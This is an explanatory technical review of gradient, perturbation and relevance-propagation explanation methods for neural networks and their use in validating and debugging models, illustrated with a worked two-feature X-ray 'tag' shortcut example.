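# Gradient, perturbation and intrinsic explanations of neural networks, and their use in validation and debugging

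## What explanations of neural networks are meant to show

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as the judgement that a patient has a disease. Developers choose the network's general form, and training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers inside it until the outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. Explanation methods are techniques for finding which parts of an input, or which steps inside the network, produced a particular output. Research on them is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Some of the demand for it comes from law. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires the design of high-risk systems to "enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately".

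The methods fall roughly into three families. Gradient methods trace the output back through the network's layers to the input. Perturbation methods change the input and record the effect on the output. Intrinsic methods build the explanation into the network's architecture or training.

### From input to score

A network is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one number for each class it can choose between. Most explanations concern only the score, which is the output for one chosen class before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write this score as f(x) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of the mathematics of these methods.

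The function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, and each number that a layer produces is the value of a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are together called the parameters.

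The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input, using the chain rule to multiply the slopes of successive layers. During training, developers use backpropagation to find how the network's error depends on the weights, so that they can adjust the weights to reduce it. To explain an output, they keep the weights fixed and continue the pass back to the input.

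Anyone with a copy of a neural network can look at all of its parameters, but they can be hard to interpret even when the network is very small. A textbook chapter, artint.info's *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, describes a network with two units between input and output that can approximate the rule "if x then y, otherwise z" using hand-picked weights. One unit switches on when x and y are both true, and the other when x is false and z is true. Training on the same rule also gave a good network, within 1 percent of the right answer in the worst case. But its weights, which included numbers like 2.47, 0.0000236 and −2.74, did not follow this plan, and another training run can give quite different ones. That network has eleven parameters, while the chapter's network for recognising handwritten digits, which is still tiny, has 407,050.

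### Attributions

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, a number meant to measure how much one part of the input mattered for the score. The attributions for one image or text make up an attribution map, which people usually view as a heatmap over the picture or as highlighting on the words. Sarpong and Commey treat attribution as a narrow problem within explanation, which can also take the form of similar examples, rules, or a change to the input that would have altered the output. They also distinguish it from interpretability, by which they mean how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone.

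Measuring how much a feature mattered requires a point of comparison. Many methods therefore use a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, and aim for completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the model's score for the input minus its score for the baseline. Completeness does not determine how to divide this total among the features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, or what quantity to pass back through the layers. Two methods can give different attributions for the same output even when neither has a programming error.

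### What each family of methods needs

Gradient and perturbation methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a network that was not trained to provide them. An intrinsic explanation comes from the network itself, whose architecture or training makes it produce the explanation along with its output. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, describe a common method called joint training, in which the network learns to predict and explain at the same time by minimising the average of α · L(prediction) + L(explanation) over the training examples. Each L measures how far the prediction or explanation is from its target, and α sets how much accurate predictions count relative to good explanations.

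Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, because backpropagation cannot run without the weights, but they take little computation. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, the simplest ones require one forward pass, which computes the score from the input, and one backward pass.

Perturbation methods need only the ability to run the network on altered inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts attribution methods by the access they need. This difference matters in practice because many companies offer their networks only through an online interface that hides the architecture and weights, as Das and Rad point out in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020). The drawback of perturbation methods is the number of runs. Blanking out each pixel of a 28-by-28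 image in turn takes 784 runs besides the original one, and blanking out every possible pair would take another 306,936. Pairs and larger groups can't be ignored, because the result depends strongly on how many features are removed together, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warns. The same paper mentions that one perturbation method of that time could take up to hours for a single image.

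Intrinsic methods require control over training, so someone who receives a finished network cannot use them. Ras and colleagues call them arguably the most difficult methods to apply. They require specialist knowledge and probably more computing power, and the parts that must train together can interfere with each other. Some also need a data set with explanations supplied by people, which is slow and difficult to make.

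### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that researchers often confuse the two. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces justifications for a model's decisions. These are likely to sound right because the generator imitates human explanations, but they are not guaranteed to describe the model's computation. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

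An explanation can be unfaithful and still help its users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, distrust those outputs, and make better decisions, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model produced its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgments of an explanation's quality. A person who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

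They apply the same standard to intrinsic explanations, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone still has to verify. They do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information. They would rather measure whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input.

Researchers have since applied the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to large language models, whose fluency makes it easy to forget. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may be highly plausible but unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because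 nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the substitutes that researchers measure rest on different assumptions.

### Validation and debugging

Haufe and colleagues list several purposes people have for explanations, including scientific discovery and advising someone, such as a loan applicant, who wants a different decision. Two uses, validation and debugging, concern the quality of the network itself. Validation means trying to establish whether a network works for the right reasons. In their example, a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more on learning that it was based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous, and might dismiss the network if the diagnosis was based on something known to have no link with cancer. However, they doubt that current attribution methods can support this kind of inference. Accuracy on test images is a poor substitute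 for validation when those images come from the same source as the training images and share their quirks.

Debugging is the search for what is wrong and where, in order to fix it. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018) applied the term only to networks that perform unacceptably or fail to converge, meaning that training never settles on a solution. This leaves out networks that do well on all the available data for a bad reason. The wider definition in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) suits the present subject better. Under it, a bug is any contamination of the learning or prediction process that makes the network predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors.

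Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by their source. Some come from the training data. If every bird in the training images appears against a blue sky, the network may learn to associate blue sky with birds. Others are in the model's parameters, as when a coding mistake resets weights to their starting values and erases what the network had learned. The rest come from the inputs the network receives in use, such as images processed differently from the training images. The fix depends on the kind of bug, so more varied photographs may fix the bird classifier but will not restore weights that have been reset. An explanation method that exposes one kind well may not expose the others, so Adebayo and colleagues tested methods on networks with planted bugs of each kind.

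*Robust Explainability* notes in its advice to practitioners that when an attribution map used for debugging looks wrong, the error may be in the network or in the explanation method, and it is unclear how to tell which. One remedy is to test the explanation methods on a network small enough to analyze by hand.

### The tag example

Take a network that reads two features from a chest X-ray. The feature x1 is 1 if the image shows a sign of disease and 0 if it doesn't; x2 is 1 if the image carries a particular hospital's tag and 0 if it doesn't. The score for "diseased" is

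f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

The expression on the right describes a network with one ReLU unit, which has a weight of −1 on each feature and a bias of 1, and an output that subtracts the unit's value from 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a network of this form, without the X-rays, to show where several attribution methods go wrong. We call the version with the X-rays the tag example. Its two features give only four cases to check.

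| Sign of disease, x1 | Hospital tag, x2 | ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | Score, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training could produce such a network if all the diseased patients in the training data came from the hospital that tags its images, and all the healthy ones came from elsewhere. The data would then contain only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), and f gives the right answer for both. It would also give the right answer for every test image collected in the same way, and for a sick patient from another hospital, (1,0). It is wrong only for (0,1), a healthy patient whose X-ray has the tag. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues classify this as a fault in the training data.

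A sick patient from the tagging hospital has the input (1,1) and a score of 1, which either feature alone would have produced. With (0,0) as the baseline, completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 1, but the whole amount could go to the sign of disease or to the tag, or be split between them.

The debugging question is whether the network uses the tag, and we can test this directly. With the tag but no sign of disease, the score is f(0,1) = 1, whereas with neither feature it is f(0,0) = 0. The network therefore uses the tag, in the sense that changing only the tag can change the score. There is little doubt here, since a healthy patient with the tag gets the same score as a sick one, although Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning in general.

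The direct test is seldom so easy with a real network. An image has many thousands of pixels, the developer doesn't know that some of them form a tag, and there may be no X-rays of healthy patients that carry it. The developer does have images like (1,1) and a choice of explanation methods. A map that highlighted only the sign of disease would look reasonable to a radiologist, but it would hide the fault. For debugging, the method has to highlight the tag at (1,1), where the network's answer happens to be correct.

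## Gradients of the output with respect to the input

The simplest gradient method computes the slope of the score for each pixel and displays the sizes of the slopes as a heatmap. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, called this heatmap a saliency map. They begin with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w1x1 + ... + wdxd + c, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but for a small change δ to an image x, calculus supplies a weighted sum that comes close:

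f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + w1δ1 + ... + wdδd, where wi = ∂f/∂xi at x.

This is the first-order Taylor approximation, and its weights are the gradient. The saliency map shows |wi| at each pixel. A colour image has three weights per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

One backward pass computes every wi. It starts with the value 1 at the score and works back layer by layer. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the value by each input's weight. At a ReLU, it keeps the value if the sum entering the unit was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Where an input feeds several units, it adds up the values that come back from them. In the tag example with neither feature present, the output subtracts the ReLU's value, so the starting 1 becomes −1. The sum entering the ReLU is 1, so the −1 passes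 through unchanged. Each feature has a weight of −1, which turns the value back into 1. The gradient at (0,0) is therefore (1,1).

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate objects, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs labelled only with what they showed. They took the brightest 5 percent of each map as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30 percent as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based program to find the object's outline from these samples. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, this method had an error of 46.4 percent. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9 percent. The maps clearly carry information about where the object is, but this is a weaker result than showing what the network relied on, since a shortcut such as a hospital tag often lies outside the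 object.

### Saturation and noise

For the sick patient from the tagging hospital, the sum entering the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The ReLU is therefore off and passes no gradient back, so the gradient at (1,1) is (0,0). The score has saturated, meaning it no longer responds to small changes in the features that raised it. The saliency map is blank and would not show a developer the tag, although either feature alone would have raised the score from 0 to 1.

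A real network has many units, and some of them stay on, so its gradient maps are seldom blank. The maps highlight whatever input features those units still respond to. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that this causes gradients to concentrate on irrelevant features in practice.

Saliency maps of real photographs are also speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that look unimportant. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) think the speckle is more likely to come from slopes that fluctuate over tiny distances than from a network that really depends on scattered pixels. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the slope similar from one piece to the next. To illustrate this, they moved one photograph a short way towards a slightly noisy copy that people could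 not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed greatly.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the n gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε1) + ... + ∇f(x + εn)],

where ∇f is the gradient and each εk is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and more than 50 samples made little visible difference. These settings have lasted. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses noise of 5 to 20 percent and about 50 samples to clean up maps of the influential pixels in training images. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes two variants, NoiseGrad, which adds the noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both the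 weights and the image.

In the original paper, Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found the smoothed maps more visually coherent, but they had no measure of whether the maps had become more accurate. Smoothing can also introduce noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy samples fall outside the valid range, for example with pixels brighter than white, and puts the resulting noise at up to 12.62 percent.

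SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. Around (1,1), a noisy sample has a nonzero gradient only when the noise brings x1 + x2 below 1. With σ = 0.2 this happens in about one sample in 5,000, so an average of 50 samples will almost always be (0,0).

### Gradient times input

A slope measures what would happen if a feature changed, without regard to how much of the feature is present. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

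ai = xi × ∂f/∂xi.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets the product of a feature's gradient and its input value as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the feature were set to zero. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the estimate is exact and the attributions add up to f(x) − f(0). The sign of the product shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score.

At (1,1) the attributions are still (0,0), because multiplying a zero slope by 1 gives zero. This correctly estimates the effect of setting either feature alone to zero, since the other feature keeps the score at 1. But setting both to zero lowers the score by 1, which the attributions don't reflect.

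Multiplying the gradient by the input creates its own problem, which Smilkov and colleagues illustrate with a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the ball gets no attribution, even if the network used it to recognise the image. They also warn that some of the sharpness in these maps may come from the image itself, because an edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

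### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues approached saturation by asking what properties any attribution method should have. They distrusted empirical tests because removing pixels creates an unnatural image. They found no test that could separate the effect of the unnatural image from a fault in the network or the attribution method.

They treat two properties, which they call axioms, as fundamental:

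- Sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions, however different their weights.

Gradients have the second property, because a function's slope does not depend on how the function is written, but they lack sensitivity. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which the next section describes, handle saturation better but can give different attributions for equivalent networks.

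Integrated gradients gets both properties by adding up gradients along a path, so that it includes the region where the score was still rising. Let b be the baseline and move from b to x in a straight line, with α running from 0 to 1. The point reached at α is b + α(x − b), and each feature changes at the constant rate xi − bi. By the chain rule, the score at that point changes at the rate

(x1 − b1) × ∂f/∂x1 + ... + (xd − bd) × ∂f/∂xd.

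The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole change, f(x) − f(b). The rate has one term per feature, so the integral splits into one part per feature, and these parts are the attributions:

ai = (xi − bi) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα, with α from 0 to 1.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method satisfies completeness. Sensitivity follows from completeness because, if x and b differ in only one feature, xi − bi = 0 for all the others and the whole change is attributed to that feature. The method uses only gradients, so it also satisfies implementation invariance.

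In the tag example with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the path runs through the points (α, α), and the score along it is min(1, 2α). The gradient is (1,1) until α reaches one half and (0,0) after that. Each feature therefore gets 1 × ½ = 0.5, and the attributions (0.5, 0.5) add up to 1, the difference in score between the input and the baseline. They reveal the tag at (1,1), as debugging requires. A score of (x1 + x2)/2 would give the same attributions, although each feature would then supply half the score and neither would be enough alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

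A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check on whether there are enough steps. In the tag example, 10 steps give attributions of 0.4 each, which total 0.8 instead of 1, so the steps are too coarse. With 100 steps, each attribution is 0.49.

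Sundararajan and colleagues found the method useful for debugging from the start. When they applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, it gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, they found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

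### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. A near-zero score is not enough on its own. If the baseline were a photograph of a microscope, altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, the attributions would contain traces of the alteration.

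The factor xi − bi means that a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets no attribution, whatever the network does with it. With a black baseline, the black ball disappears from this map too. A white baseline would reveal the ball and hide the white background. In a chest X-ray, a black baseline would hide any evidence that consists of black pixels.

Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the input. These can give very different results. The table shows integrated gradients for the sick patient with the tag, (1,1), assuming that half of the training examples are (0,0) and half are (1,1).

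| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution to the sign of disease | Attribution to the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature, (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tag only, (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the training data, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each training example in turn, results averaged | 0.5 on average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average of the data is a natural choice of baseline, but here the score has already saturated at that point. The input and the baseline therefore have the same score, so the attributions satisfy completeness by summing to zero, and they do not reveal the tag.

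### Choosing the path

The derivation works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, and each path gives a complete set of attributions. In the tag example, the score rises one for one with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, so the attributions are the coordinates of the point where the path crosses the line x1 + x2 = 1. The straight path crosses at (0.5, 0.5). A path that adds the tag first and then the sign of disease gives (0, 1), and the opposite order gives (1, 0), which hides the fault.

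Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by a symmetry requirement. If swapping two features never changes the score, and the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal attributions. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients guarantees this. Methods that average over several paths can guarantee it too, as Shapley values do, but their attributions sometimes differ from those of integrated gradients. For the score min(x1, x2) at (1,3), with baseline (0,0), integrated gradients attributes the whole score to x1, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives more sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but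 someone who prefers the Shapley result has no reason to accept all of them.

Most research on other paths has the practical aim of avoiding the erratic gradients that may occur at odd inputs, such as a half-faded photograph. Guided integrated gradients first changes the features with the smallest gradients, to avoid steep and irregular regions. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. Other methods use a second, image-generating network to make each point on the path look like a real photograph.

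*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, published in May 2026, brings in large structures before fine detail. It treats the difference between image and baseline as a matrix for each colour channel and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

x − b = σ1P1 + σ2P2 + ... + σRPR, with σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ... ≥ σR.

Each pattern Pk is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Patterns with a large σk tend to contain outlines and strong contrasts, and those with a small σk texture and noise. Each pattern fades in over a fraction ω of the path, starting at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σk/σ1), so patterns with a larger σk start earlier. With ω = 1, all the patterns fade in together and the path is straight. The experiments used ω = 0.4.

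The main test inserts pixels into an image, or deletes them from it, in an order based on their attributions. A good order raises the network's confidence quickly during insertion and lowers it quickly during deletion. DiffID is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better. These are the results on ImageNet photographs for three widely used networks.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
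|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path had the best DiffID in seven of nine combinations of network and dataset, which included two further sets of photographs, of pets and flowers. It also did best in a test where a network is retrained after the highlighted pixels are removed. Removing half of the pixels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to about 30 percent. The brightest point of the map lay on the labelled object in 66.9 percent of cases, compared with 64.8 percent for the blurred path. Each image took 1.21 seconds instead of 1.05.

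The improvement over the straight path is large, but some of the other methods also used different baselines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the path. In a pilot study on text, which has no outlines to introduce first, the spectral path came close to the straight one only when ω was large. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* warns that the mathematical argument for the path does not establish that the attributions are faithful.

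Debugging may also become harder. A small hospital tag is fine detail and could enter late, after larger structures have already saturated the score. In the tag example, a feature that enters after saturation receives no attribution. Tests that score maps higher for staying on the object would count the tag's omission as an improvement.

### Whether large gradients mark the features a network uses

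All these methods assume that gradients carry information about how the network decides. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that this assumption can fail completely for the scores that most methods explain. A classifier turns its scores f1, ..., fC into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(fi) by the sum of exp(fj) over all classes. Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. So the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

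In the tag example, suppose the network gives "healthy" a constant score of 0, and we add g = 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 to both scores. The network still assigns every patient the same probabilities, and the score for "diseased" is still 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1). But integrated gradients now gives (1,0), attributing all of the score to the sign of disease and none to the tag. Completeness still holds. So does implementation invariance, because the new scores are different functions from the old ones even though the probabilities are the same. Explaining the difference between the two scores avoids the problem, because g cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret add that even networks with nearly identical losses, the errors that training minimises, can have very different gradients if one loss has a tiny, rapid ripple.

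Ordinary training does not seem to produce such extreme cases, and Srinivas and Fleuret asked why its gradients look sensible. A classifier's scores can also be read as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look meaningful when this implicit model resembles the real data. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that moved the implicit model closer to the data or further from it. They then used the gradients to rank pixels by importance, deleted the least important ones, and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least for the networks with a better implicit model and most for the network with a worse one.

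They also used the gradients of all these networks to choose which pixels to delete from the ordinary network's input. Gradients from the networks with better implicit models worked better for this than the ordinary network's own, so a good map may mostly reflect the data rather than the network it came from. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of the scores to interpret classifiers. If there is no alternative, they recommend using networks trained with a penalty on large gradients or on a poor implicit model.

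Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful for classification. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and another on only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. It was more accurate for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers. For clothing images, the gradients did no better than a random ranking. For standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative when the new networks saw less than 40 percent of the pixels.

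This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, but the original network may have used different information. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a data set where they knew which part of each image a network would use. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, and either can be on top. Networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

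Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where other images have their useful features. They proved that it can happen in a simplified version of the task, with a very wide network that has one hidden layer. In that setting, the gradient is equally large at every position where the signal could appear and zero everywhere else. The gradient still measures the slope correctly, since a network that must process digits in both halves has to respond to changes in both. But it is misleading as an explanation of which half determined a particular prediction.

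In the same experiments, the gradients of adversarially trained networks were much better. Adversarial training shows a network images with small changes chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. The gradients of these networks ranked pixels sensibly on all four collections of photographs and highlighted only the digit on BlockMNIST.

Two later papers explain why. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the fact that realistic images are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. They prove that, for small amounts of noise, a network's gradients point in directions that keep the image realistic exactly to the extent that its score ignores changes in directions that don't. They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class, lie only on the parts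 of the image that carry information about the label. In their experiments, networks trained to resist noise or adversarial changes came closer to this ideal.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, address why the maps of such networks have few bright pixels. They study networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and a training objective that is close to adversarial training. As the data and the number of units grow and the adversarial changes shrink, training selects, from the classifiers that make the fewest errors, one that minimises

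average of (|∂f/∂x1| + ... + |∂f/∂xd|) + a penalty for complexity.

Penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to push many of the terms to zero, which leaves a sparse map. The theorem, published in October 2026, does not cover deep networks, but experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same reduction in gradients.

Under either result, a network can still rely on a shortcut. In the data behind the tag example, the tag carries as much information about the label as the disease does, so it counts as signal under the definition of Srinivas and colleagues. The penalty that Lunk and colleagues derive does not favour dropping the tag either, because among weighted sums that give 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), it is smallest for 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, which uses both features equally. The gradient of that score is (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, so a saliency map would at least show the tag. But adversarial training produces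 a different network, and the clearer map describes that network rather than the original.

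## Propagating relevance backwards through the layers

Several methods leave the network unchanged but modify the backward pass to propagate a quantity other than the gradient. The earliest aimed to produce sharper images. Later ones try to divide the output score among the inputs, rather than measure how sensitive it is to each input.

Most of these methods were developed for convolutional networks, the classic design for images. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. One filter's responses form a feature map. Max-pooling layers shrink these maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and the backward pass sends all of the neighbourhood's relevance to the position that held that value.

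### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method and the guided backpropagation of Springenberg and colleagues were early attempts at sharper maps. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution computes the same thing as the gradient except at the ReLU units, and guided backpropagation also differs only there. Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU on the forward pass, and r the value that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass. The three methods pass back the following values:

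- Gradient: r if z > 0, otherwise 0.
- Deconvolution: r if r > 0, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: r if both z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0.

A negative r means that raising the unit's value would lower the score. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard these values, which removes much of the speckle, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists high-resolution heatmaps as the main strength of both methods. But a feature can also raise the score by switching off a unit that lowers it, as both features do in the tag example. The output there subtracts the unit, so the value arriving at the ReLU is always −1. The gradient passes this −1 back when neither feature is present, but deconvolution and guided backpropagation always replace it with 0, so their maps are blank for all four inputs.

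### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in 2015. It starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the input. The total should stay the same at every layer, which is the conservation principle. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which later clustered LRP maps to find shortcuts, writes the result as

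R1 + ... + Rd = f(x),

where Ri is the relevance of feature i. Unlike completeness, this equation subtracts no score for a baseline.

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each unit contributed on the forward pass. If unit j has the value aj and a connection of weight wjk to unit k in the next layer, it contributes zjk = aj × wjk. Write zk for the sum of all contributions to unit k, including its bias. Then

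Rj = sum over k of (zjk / zk) × Rk.

The bias also receives a share of the relevance. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) points out that the rule conserves relevance from layer to layer if the network has no biases or the rule leaves them out.

Suppose three units with values 2, 1 and 3 feed a single ReLU unit through weights 2, 1 and −1, with no bias. Their contributions are 4, 1 and −3, so the ReLU unit's value is 2. In this example, its relevance is also 2. The table shows how five LRP rules divide that relevance among the three inputs.

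| Rule | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
| Positive-only (z+) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.29 | 0.57 | −0.86 | 2 |

The basic rule divides by zk, so it can produce very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the third weight were −1.6, the contributions would add up to 0.2, and the basic rule would assign relevances of 40, 10 and −48. The epsilon rule reduces these values by adding ε to the denominator (or subtracting it if the denominator is negative), but some relevance is lost. With ε = 0.5, the relevances become about 11, 3 and −14, which add up to 0.57 instead of 2. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used ε = 0.1, which it describes as relatively large, to get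 a smoother result.

The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the rest:

Rj = sum over k of (z⁺jk / z⁺k) × Rk, where z⁺jk = max(0, zjk) and z⁺k is the sum of these.

Because ReLU values are never negative, the positive-only rule keeps only the connections with positive weights above the input layer. The alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The gamma rule keeps all contributions but multiplies the positive ones by 1 + γ. The gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows, according to *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022).

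Researchers have mostly chosen among these rules by trial. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 (the positive-only rule) was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that combining different rules at different layers had also worked well on image networks.

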